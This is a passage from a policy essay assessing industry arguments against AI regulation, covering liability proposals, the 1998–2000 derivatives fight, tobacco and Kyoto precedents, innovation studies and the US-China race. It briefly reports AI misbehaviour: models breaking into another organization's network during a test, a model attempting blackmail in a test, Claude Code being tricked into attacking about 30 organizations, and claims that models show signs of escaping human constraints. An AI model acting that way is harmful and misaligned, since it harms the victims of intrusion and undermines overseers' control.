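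The proposal has advantages. If a bank illegally refuses loans to black applicants, a law on lending applies whether the bank used a chatbot or a spreadsheet, and nobody has to define AI. The proposal also suits open models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developers cannot supervise every user. Calcalist reported that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others publicly warned legislators that "premature restrictions on open models" could drive innovation overseas.

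In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works badly when the people responsible cannot pay for the damage or are likely to escape a lawsuit. A criminal who used a model to help make a biological weapon could never compensate the victims. Harm can also occur before a model has users in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's models were undergoing a test when they broke into another organization's network in July 2026. For similar reasons, governments inspect the designs of aircraft and medicines as well as punishing careless pilots and doctors.

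In practice, the proposal's supporters accept some rules on development. a16z's own plan for Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, begins with punishing harmful uses, but its fourth item is a national transparency standard for models, which would place a duty on developers. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that federal agencies should oversee the safety of frontier models while states policed harmful uses. He was partly dividing work between levels of government, and he did not rule out oversight of the technology itself.

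### Derivatives, 1998 to 2000

The closest precedent comes from finance. By the 1990s banks were selling large numbers of swaps, derivatives in which two parties exchange payments. A company worried about rising interest rates, for example, could pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one. The parties negotiated these contracts privately, or "over the counter", so no exchange recorded them and no regulator could see the whole market.

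Brooksley Born became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1996. The agency had exempted many swaps from most of its rules in 1993, and she wanted to know whether the exemption still made sense for a much larger market. On May 7, 1998, the commission published a request for comments that raised possible safeguards, such as record-keeping and capital requirements. The commission proposed no rule and said it was open to loosening its controls as well as tightening them.

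Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission Chairman Arthur Levitt responded the same day, saying they had "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences". In July Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, told the Senate that Born's questions had "cast the shadow of regulatory uncertainty over an otherwise thriving market". He said the parties to these contracts were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves. The swaps dealers' trade association also opposed her, but her most influential opponents were public officials.

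They had one good reason for concern. Federal law generally prohibited trading futures contracts outside an exchange, and if a court had ruled that some swaps were futures, the party losing money on such a swap could have refused to pay. If Born's questions made that ruling more likely, they could have done damage even if no regulation followed. AI has no obvious equivalent, because an agency can ask a developer about its models without putting existing contracts in doubt.

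In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund holding derivatives with a face value of over a trillion dollars, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing wider damage, arranged for 14 financial firms to put about $3.6 billion into it. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, called the episode a wake-up call. The next month Congress nevertheless barred the commission from making new rules on swaps until the following March, and Born left in 1999.

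That November a group of senior officials, including Rubin's successor Summers and Greenspan, recommended that Congress exempt most of the market. They wrote that legal uncertainty could "discourage innovation and growth of these important markets" and drive business abroad. Congress agreed in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it attached to a large spending bill in December 2000. The act excluded most financial derivatives traded privately between large parties from the commission's authority. It also kept the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating most swaps, except to pursue fraud and similar abuses, and preempted state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

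The officials were right that the market would flourish. The face value of privately traded derivatives grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008, though the sums at risk were far smaller. Some of that growth was in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG sold them on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to cover the losses. The government began to rescue AIG in September 2008 and had committed about $182 billion by the following spring.

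The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the 2000 act was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". One dissenting member, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy instead. Interest rate swaps, which made up most of the market, caused relatively little trouble, and credit default swaps were still rare when Born asked her questions. Nobody can be sure that her agency would have restrained AIG. But she had wanted to find out how large the risks were (p and H in the arithmetic above), and her opponents persuaded Congress to stop her before she could. Levitt said in 2009 that Born had warned them and "we didn't listen", which suggests he had been sincere but mistaken. Congress put much of the market under supervision with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

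### Why tobacco and fossil fuel companies used it less

For most of the twentieth century, a cigarette maker could not easily promise a better cigarette, because a safer one implied that the others were dangerous. In the 1970s, scientists at Liggett developed a cigarette whose tar caused fewer tumours when painted on mice. The company never sold it. James Mold, one of the scientists, later testified that Liggett's lawyers feared the product would count against the company in lawsuits over ordinary cigarettes.

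The argument became more useful to tobacco companies once they had new kinds of products to sell. In 1988 R.J. Reynolds introduced Premier, which heated tobacco and barely burned it, and medical groups asked the Food and Drug Administration to regulate it as a drug. Reynolds withdrew it within a year, mainly because smokers disliked it. Since 2009 companies have needed the agency's permission to sell new tobacco products. E-cigarette makers complain that slow reviews keep smokers from less harmful alternatives. The complaint has some merit, since the agency has authorized several e-cigarettes on the ground that they can benefit adult smokers. But the industry's earlier innovations give regulators reason to be careful. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that "light" cigarettes had not reduced disease, partly because smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more.

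Oil and coal companies had a similar difficulty, since many of the inventions that could reduce emissions, such as cheap solar panels, would also replace their products. Carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from exhaust gases and stores it underground, was an exception, and companies promoted it as a reason to keep burning fossil fuels. But when the Environmental Protection Agency required partial capture at new coal plants in 2015, coal and power companies objected that the technology was not ready. They were defending an old product against a rule that relied on new technology, whereas AI companies say that regulation threatens the new technology itself. Regulation did much to bring about one of the earliest large capture projects. Norway began taxing offshore carbon emissions in 1991, and five years later its state oil company started burying about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide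 a year beneath the North Sea.

### What researchers have measured

Economists have tested the second premise in other industries, and some results support it. In France, many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen compared companies on either side of that line, using patents to measure innovation. Companies just below 50 employees were noticeably less likely to innovate, and when demand in their markets grew, they responded with fewer new patents than other companies did. Expanding would have brought them under the rules, so they had less to gain from a successful invention. The paper estimates that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. Nearly all of the loss was in minor improvements, and the paper found little effect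 on radical inventions.

The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, seems to have had a larger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimate that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They consider the missing new apps the more serious loss, because nobody can tell in advance which will become popular. They did not put a value on the privacy that people gained, so the study supports the second premise but cannot settle the third.

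Investors also pulled back at first. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) found that European technology ventures had 17.6% fewer deals a week than expected from the American trend, and that the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The study covers only the first months after the law took effect. Some of the money may have gone to American companies instead, which would be a loss to Europe but not to innovation as a whole.

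Other research suggests that regulation can encourage innovation. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental rules make companies innovate, sometimes enough to repay the cost of complying. Economists now distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, that rules stimulate innovation, from a strong version, that rules make companies more competitive. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that a 1% rise in American industries' spending on pollution control was followed by a rise of about 0.15% in their research spending, but found no increase in patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven countries and found strong support for the weak version and none for the strong one. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) estimated that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon patents among the companies it covered by as much as 10%,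 without reducing their other patents.

These studies measure different things. A carbon price rewards companies for inventing ways to pollute less, so an increase in low-carbon patents is roughly what its designers wanted. The data protection law restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on to make money. An AI rule could have either kind of effect. A duty to test models might lead to better testing methods, while a ban on training with certain data might just produce weaker models.

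Approval before sale, the system Altman called disastrous, has been common for medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to American regulators waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than companies that followed with similar devices. The delay penalized pioneers, but the novelty of the technology explained little of it, and waits became shorter once the regulator published clear guidelines.

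There is much less direct evidence on AI rules, partly because many are so new. Colorado's legislature, for instance, postponed its AI law before it had taken effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as more people used tools that get around such blocks. The study shows that losing access to AI can quickly reduce output, but because it covers a ban on use, it provides little evidence about the effects of safety duties for developers.

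The research on other industries does suggest which features of an AI rule would matter most.

| Feature of the rule | What researchers found elsewhere | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin at a certain size | French companies near the line innovated less | California's SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so most start-ups were far from the line |
| The same duties apply to small and large companies | Many apps left the market and fewer entered | A broad law on "high-risk" AI could discourage small developers |
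| Approval with unclear criteria | Pioneers in medical devices waited longer | An open-ended licence could delay the most novel models |
| Companies choose how to meet a goal | Low-carbon patents increased | A safety target could encourage better safety methods |

Large companies do not always favour the forms of regulation that are easiest on new companies. In July 2026 Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for such a process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

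A time limit would also help. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government test models for up to 30 days before full release. If Congress made the test compulsory but kept the deadline, each release would be at most a month late, losing about a twelfth of a year's benefit. Altman has said that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, or roughly 17% a month. A month's delay is therefore a real loss, but legislators could weigh it against whatever the tests were likely to catch. They could not do this for a licence with no deadline, so the industry's warning is much stronger in that case.

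## The argument that foreign rivals will win

The harm from delaying AI also depends on what other countries do. If American companies must wait a month for a government test and Chinese companies don't have to, the United States loses a month of benefits and perhaps part of its lead. This adds a second expected loss from the rule, q × S, where S is what the country would lose if a rival took the lead and q is how much the rule raises the chance of that. Senator Ted Cruz put S very high when he called a Chinese victory "catastrophic" after the Senate hearing of May 2025, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. With S that large, a rule can look too dangerous even if q is tiny. People who want strict rules to prevent an AI disaster reason the same way about p × H, so describing a terrible outcome isn't enough for either side to win the argument.

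The argument presents an ordinary rule as a sacrifice that one country makes alone. It also makes a company's interest look like the nation's, by claiming that whatever slows the company helps foreign rivals. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies, warned that "overreaching government rules" would give "an advantage to global competitors". Supporters of a rule then have to defend its effect on national security as well as the rule itself.

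Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that America must win the race and also "get safety right" (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Representative Dusty Johnson replied that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how far the pursuit of safety might reduce the chance of winning. Clark had come to warn about AI that could help make weapons or that had tried blackmail in a test, but he answered Johnson with a commercial argument, that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars.

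For the argument to succeed against a particular rule, three things must be true:

1. The rule would slow American companies enough to affect the lead.
2. The rival would not accept similar limits.
3. Losing the lead would harm national security.

The argument is stronger against some rules than others. A long wait for permission to train a model could affect America's lead over China, but China seems unlikely to gain much from California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. For the argument to justify relaxing a rule, doing so must also protect the lead better than alternatives such as building more power stations.

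### The race in Congress

The May 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". In his opening statement (reproduced in Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*), Cruz said that America "has to beat China", but he took his examples of bad regulation from Europe and the Biden administration and did not mention that China regulates AI too.

Senator Tim Sheehy asked the four executives to say in five words what they needed from the government to win. Brad Smith of Microsoft asked for more electricians and broader AI education, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave wanted it to be easier to "build large things". Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD asked for policies to "help us run faster", and Sam Altman asked for policy that took account of supply chains. In reply, none of them asked for relief from AI safety rules, although Altman attacked preapproval later in the hearing. Their answers suggest that they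 considered electricity, construction and skills at least as important to the race as relief from those rules.

In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce official said that leading the AI race required "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation". At the June hearing, Representative Darin LaHood used the race as a reason for a single federal rule, asking whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hurt the country's chances against China.

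In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, told a House subcommittee that talk of winning the AI race with China was now "commonplace". "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and he asked what strategies the country had. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that other legislators cited the race that month in support of quite different policies. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used the story of a race "to unlock" policies that deserved to be judged on their own merits.

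In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), the chief executive of Scale AI told a House committee that China led in data and that the country that won on data would "almost certainly" win the AI race. He asked for a national data reserve and public investment in data for AI, which Scale AI sells. A year later, André Carson, a Democrat, argued in *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* that a lead in AI would let Americans write their own rules, including protections for workers and civil rights.

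| Speaker | What the race was a reason for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI, April 2025 | Public investment in data for AI | Wang |
| Senator Bernie Moreno, Republican, May 2025 | Natural gas instead of wind and solar power | Lima-Strong |
| Representative Ritchie Torres, Democrat, June 2025 | Keeping tax credits for clean energy | House Select Committee on China |
| Representative Andy Barr, Republican, January 2026 | More coal power | Roll Call |
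| Representative Brett Guthrie, Republican, January 2026 | Waiving environmental requirements for some mineral refineries | Roll Call |
| Representative André Carson, Democrat, April 2026 | Easier immigration and more research funding | Carson |

Moreno, Torres and Barr could all be right that AI needs more electricity, but the race does not show which fuel to use.

Supporters of regulation also learned to use the argument. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Members of both parties warned at the same hearing that America could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). In September the Senate majority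 leader, John Thune, said Congress could guard against the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Thune was rejecting the claim that safety must slow AI development, but he still felt the need to reassure people about the race.

Representative Ro Khanna went further in December, telling a shadow hearing (an unofficial session legislators hold without a committee's authority) that Congress should regulate and tax AI to protect jobs. The headline of IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) presents the race itself as the threat to those jobs.

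### Chip exports

In May 2025 Cruz told the Senate, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order." In December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, used the same sentence in his statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Cruz then attacked a Biden administration rule that limited exports of AI chips, while Chhabra then asked for tighter limits.

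The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chip makers say that the restrictions can help China, because foreigners who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and the income will help Chinese companies such as Huawei improve. Nvidia and Trump administration officials applied this reasoning to China itself, saying that selling to Chinese companies would keep them reliant on American technology, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

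Chhabra believed the opposite. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designs were probably produced in a hundred times the quantity. He also doubted that China would stay dependent on American chips, because he thought the Communist Party would buy them only until Chinese factories could replace them.

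Both sides had money at stake. Brown (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* that new limits on sales to China would cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and AMD $1.5 billion. Anthropic, which buys computing power and does not sell chips, competes with Chinese developers, so limits on their chip supply could help it. But Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and presumably lost customers as a result.

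At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue, which had reached new highs since the controls began. He said Nvidia had predicted that the controls would stunt it, and the chart showed that they had not. But the chart could not show what Nvidia would have earned without the controls, or whether Chinese buyers would have remained dependent.

Both parties used the argument. Oren Cass, the chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that denying adversaries advanced computing was a matter of national security, then admitted he had copied the passage from the Trump administration. A week later the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten the controls (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). By then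 the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which Chhabra had specifically asked it not to do.

Whether to allow the sale of a chip to China depends on how quickly China could replace American chips and how much a Chinese developer could do with them before then. A legislator learns very little about either from hearing that America must beat China.

### Kyoto and the developing countries

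The clearest precedent from climate policy is the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which the US Senate passed 95 to 0 in July 1997. The senators opposed signing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted scheduled limits in the same period. The resolution was named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

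The resolution did not bind the president, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In December negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level but set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing its cost and its exemption of China and India.

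The senators were right about the exemption, and China's emissions passed America's within a decade. Their case on fairness was weaker, because in 1997 the average American emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. The argument also assumed that cuts at home would largely move pollution abroad as factories left for countries without limits, an effect economists call carbon leakage. In 2007 the UN's climate panel reported that most model estimates of leakage were between 5% and 20%. By those estimates, at least four-fifths of the reduction would have remained.

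Oil companies helped keep the rival unregulated. In 1997 industry groups complained in advertisements that the treaty was "not global". That October Lee Raymond, the chief executive of Exxon, flew to Beijing and urged developing countries to avoid limits on fossil fuels. He may have sincerely opposed limits everywhere, but if he had succeeded completely, American companies could have kept citing China's inaction indefinitely.

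The argument applies better to climate policy than to most AI policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so it has good reason to wait for others. A country that stops chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves keeps most of the benefit, whatever China does. Loss of control over a very advanced system would be more like climate change, since it could hurt people everywhere and one country's caution might not prevent it. The argument is therefore stronger against rules meant to prevent worldwide catastrophe than against consumer protection.

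### New York and London

In January 2007 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, and Senator Charles Schumer published a report, prepared by the consulting firm McKinsey, on how the city could avoid losing its financial business to London. The report warned that New York could lose tens of thousands of jobs within five years, and blamed lawsuits, immigration limits and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress had passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It praised Britain's Financial Services Authority, which relied more on broad principles than on detailed rules.

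That September, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, to withdraw their savings. In October 2008 the British government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland. Lax supervision was only one of the causes, and American banks also failed under rules the report had considered too heavy. Still, the regulator that New York was supposed to copy had missed the danger, and Parliament abolished it in 2012.

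The report had also overstated how much regulation was driving companies away. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009) found that foreign companies had become less likely to list their shares in New York mainly because the companies had changed. Those that listed there still gained a higher valuation, and this advantage had not shrunk since Sarbanes-Oxley. London attracted many small companies that would probably not have listed on a large American exchange under any rules.

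British legislators have since changed how much weight regulators must give the argument. An act of 2000 required the Financial Services Authority to consider Britain's competitive position. Parliament did not give that duty to the authority's successors after the crisis, but in 2023 it made international competitiveness and growth a secondary objective for them, to be pursued only as far as their main duties, such as keeping banks safe, allow. British banks that oppose a rule now have to show that it harms competitiveness, but they no longer have to persuade regulators that competitiveness matters.

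Financial business can move between cities more easily than an AI developer can move to China, so for American AI companies the fear is mostly that a Chinese competitor will overtake them.

Tobacco is only a weak parallel. In the 1980s American cigarette makers persuaded their government to threaten Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand with trade sanctions unless they opened their markets. The companies were attacking foreign restrictions, and nobody thought that a foreign lead in cigarettes would endanger the United States. They came closest to the AI industry's argument when they warned about smuggling, since in both cases a strict country would lose business to someone who ignores its rules.

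### How large the lead is, and what it is worth

People who describe the race disagree about who is winning. Wang called it "neck-and-neck" in April 2025, and Barr said in January 2026 that America was "on the precipice of losing". By June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gave a House committee a more useful figure in April, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged American ones by seven months on average.

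A rule that delays each release by one month for testing would cut a seven-month lead over China to six months. The lead would not shrink further with each new model, because developers can work on the next one during the test. But a licence that slowed all research by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, and if China kept its pace, the lead would disappear in about six years. The national competition argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that slows research continuously than against a short test before release.

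Even these figures hold only if the rule leaves China's speed unchanged. Chhabra accused Chinese laboratories of training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, to stay "right on our heels". If so, delaying the release of an American model would delay its imitators too. In June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House committee that what mattered was the two countries' relative speed, so the United States could adopt federal guardrails and keep its lead by slowing China down.

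There are serious reasons to want a lead in AI. Atkinson, who heads a think tank that favours rapid innovation, warned in *Comments to the House Oversight Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence and American Power* (2026) that if China dominated AI, it would gain economic leverage and probably better weapons. Representative Brian Mast argued that a lead in AI grows because AI helps to improve AI: "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

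A lead in AI does not protect a country whose rivals can use its models. Chhabra described how hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's Claude Code into attacking about 30 organizations in 2025. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Because the hackers could use an American product, they did not need China to be ahead. Stronger security requirements for that product might have made their work harder.

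### China's own rules

At the June 2025 hearing Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* then stated as fact that China "likely has no such fears". Two months before the hearing, Xi Jinping had told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks, and had called for early-warning systems and faster work on laws. Chhabra later quoted only the speech's passages about catching up.

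China regulated AI before the United States did. It has required companies to register recommendation algorithms since 2022 and has had rules on deepfakes since January 2023. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any chatbot that could influence opinion before offering it to the public. Regulators had registered more than 300 generative AI services by the spring of 2025, and that September they began to require labels on AI-generated content. Chinese developers thus work under something close to the preapproval that Altman called disastrous, and they have stayed within months of the leading American models. The founder of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips.

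Much of this regulation is censorship. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and Clark told the committee that DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with party doctrine and did no other safety work. Krishnamoorthi's staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting anorexia; Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote it. Chinese officials have also worried about holding their own companies back. They softened the draft of the 2023 chatbot rules before finalizing it, and exempted research and products not offered to the public. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that enforcement is lenient too.

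China does regulate AI, but it may not impose the particular duty an American legislator has in mind. A witness who relies on the argument should name that duty.

China may also be moving closer to American concerns. Its cabinet listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The conversation Mahnken thought missing is now taking place in one of the party's most authoritative publications, though none of this yet places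 a binding limit on advanced models.

The two governments have also begun to talk. Revell reported that before a summit in September 2026, Khanna led a House hearing on AI governance, where Miriam Vogel of EqualAI described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Trump gave no details and that China, in its own account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice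 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement that included this.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, flatly rejects the idea that China would keep racing if America slowed down. The talks show that China's position can change and that American policy may affect it, but they do not prove him right, since neither country has accepted a limit that the other can check. A legislator who takes the argument seriously could borrow the condition in the Byrd-Hagel resolution and write a rule that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one. Companies whose only objection is unfair competition with China should be able to accept such a rule.

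## Claims that regulation will cost too much or drive firms away

Companies that object to the cost of a rule may say that complying is expensive, that small firms will fail, or that large firms will leave. Each claim needs different evidence. An expensive rule may not bankrupt any company, and a rule that puts small firms out of business may benefit large ones by removing competitors. A company that threatens to leave has to show that moving would free it from the rule.

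### How a company's loss becomes a public one

Like cigarette makers, companies in other industries tend to present their own losses as losses to other people, because legislators have little reason to protect profits for their own sake. In 2018 the Mayor of London proposed banning unhealthy food advertisements on the city's public transport. For *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions* (2021), Lauber, Hunt and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain 38 responses from food and advertising businesses, 27 of which opposed the ban. KFC warned that the transport network would lose money. An association of outdoor advertisers forecast that its members would lose £375 million over five years, leaving them less to spend on bus shelters and free wifi. Subway was the only food company to discuss the cost to its own business.

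Arguments about the cost of regulation can win sympathy by focusing on small firms. The British Takeaway Campaign said that small restaurants would struggle to work out which of their dishes Transport for London's advertising ban covered. A public relations agency had set up the campaign for Just Eat, a large delivery company. Most of the businesses that supported the ban were small. Transport for London later reported that its advertising revenue had risen in the ban's first year.

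The AI industry also links its sales to jobs. Flynn told senators in June 2026 that sales abroad help American companies invest at home, "spurring job growth". This is probably true, but it doesn't show how many jobs a particular rule would eliminate. Estimating that would require knowing how much revenue the rule would remove, how much of that revenue the companies would have spent in the United States, and what the workers would do instead.

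Job gains elsewhere can outweigh the losses in a regulated industry. Tobacco companies often cited the jobs that depended on cigarettes. In 1996 the economist Kenneth Warner and colleagues pointed out that people who stop smoking spend the money on other things, which also supports jobs. They estimated that without tobacco sales, the southeastern tobacco states would have about 220,000 fewer jobs in 2000, but the country as a whole would have about 133,000 more.

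Large cost estimates often combine different kinds of loss. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from a trade association of technology companies, puts the cost at up to $97.6 billion a year. Compliance accounts for only $2.2 billion of this. The rest includes lost revenue, but revenue that an American company loses to a European competitor is not a loss to the European economy.

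### Threats to leave

In May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for regulation, Sam Altman criticized the EU's draft AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but if it could not, "we will cease operations", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained" (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023)). Kim van Sparrentak, who worked on the law in the European Parliament, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". Two days after his remark, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023). The EU adopted the act the following year, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European cities.

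Altman's remark was conditional, and the final act differed from the draft, so he may have meant it. But a company that leaves a large market loses its customers there to competitors that are willing to comply. In The Decoder's view (2023), OpenAI had never planned to give up Europe to Google.

In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a similar warning about California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could therefore avoid the law only by giving up its Californian customers. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test Kwon's prediction. California adopted a milder safety law in 2025, and ChatGPT and Claude remained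 available there.

A threat to leave can also work even if the company never carries it out. In April 2015 the bank HSBC said it was considering moving its headquarters out of London, citing regulation among its reasons. That July the British government said it would gradually cut its tax on banks' balance sheets, though it added a new tax on their profits. In February 2016 HSBC decided to stay. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have left without any concession.

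Companies more often withhold a product than leave. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a new model that handled both images and text, saying the rules were too unpredictable. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in Europe about five months later than in the US, and blamed a competition law. European customers lost something, but a legislator can weigh a five-month delay much more easily than a threat to leave.

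### Unstoppable and fragile

Leach saw a contradiction in calling AI both unstoppable and easily held back by regulation. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that anyone can send AI software around the world "at the press of a button". If so, an American law seems unlikely to do the technology much harm.

The two claims are compatible if someone will inevitably build advanced AI but a country with strict rules may lose the companies, jobs and influence that come with it. Dally suggested something like this when he urged senators to preserve the American lead.

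The claim that other countries will develop AI anyway weakens the industry's argument that regulation would forfeit AI's benefits. If the claim is true, an American rule will not deprive the world of a cure for cancer, and Americans could probably buy the cure from abroad. A witness who says that nothing can stop AI therefore cannot also count its full benefits as lost. The United States would lose only its share of the industry and any time by which the rule delayed the benefits.

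The argument that regulation drives firms away applies only to rules that a company can escape by moving. A state that restricts data centres may push them into neighbouring states, but if it regulates every model sold to its residents, a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters. Existing software may be easy to copy, but training a new frontier model requires billions of dollars' worth of data centres, which a company cannot move quickly.

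### What the AI Act was expected to cost

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation. The centre belongs to ITIF, an American think tank partly funded by technology companies. Mueller used figures from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which consultants had prepared.

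The consultants imagined an average AI system costing €170,000. They listed the tasks the law might require, such as checking data, keeping records and testing for errors, and estimated that these would take 343 hours of staff time a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, data and security tests brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's price.

To get from one system to the whole economy, they used this formula:

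cost = spending on AI × share the law covers × 17% × (1 − share of the work companies already do)

In the higher of the consultants' two forecasts, Europeans would spend about €182 billion on AI from 2021 to 2025. If the law covered all of that spending and companies were not already doing any of the work it required, the cost would be 17% of the total, or €31 billion, which matches Mueller's figure. But most of the duties in the draft applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets into a university. The consultants assumed that these made up 10% of the total and that companies already did some of the work.

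| Share of AI the law covers | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| 100%, with no allowance for existing work | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | €3.6 billion |
| 10%, the consultants' assumption | €2.4 billion |
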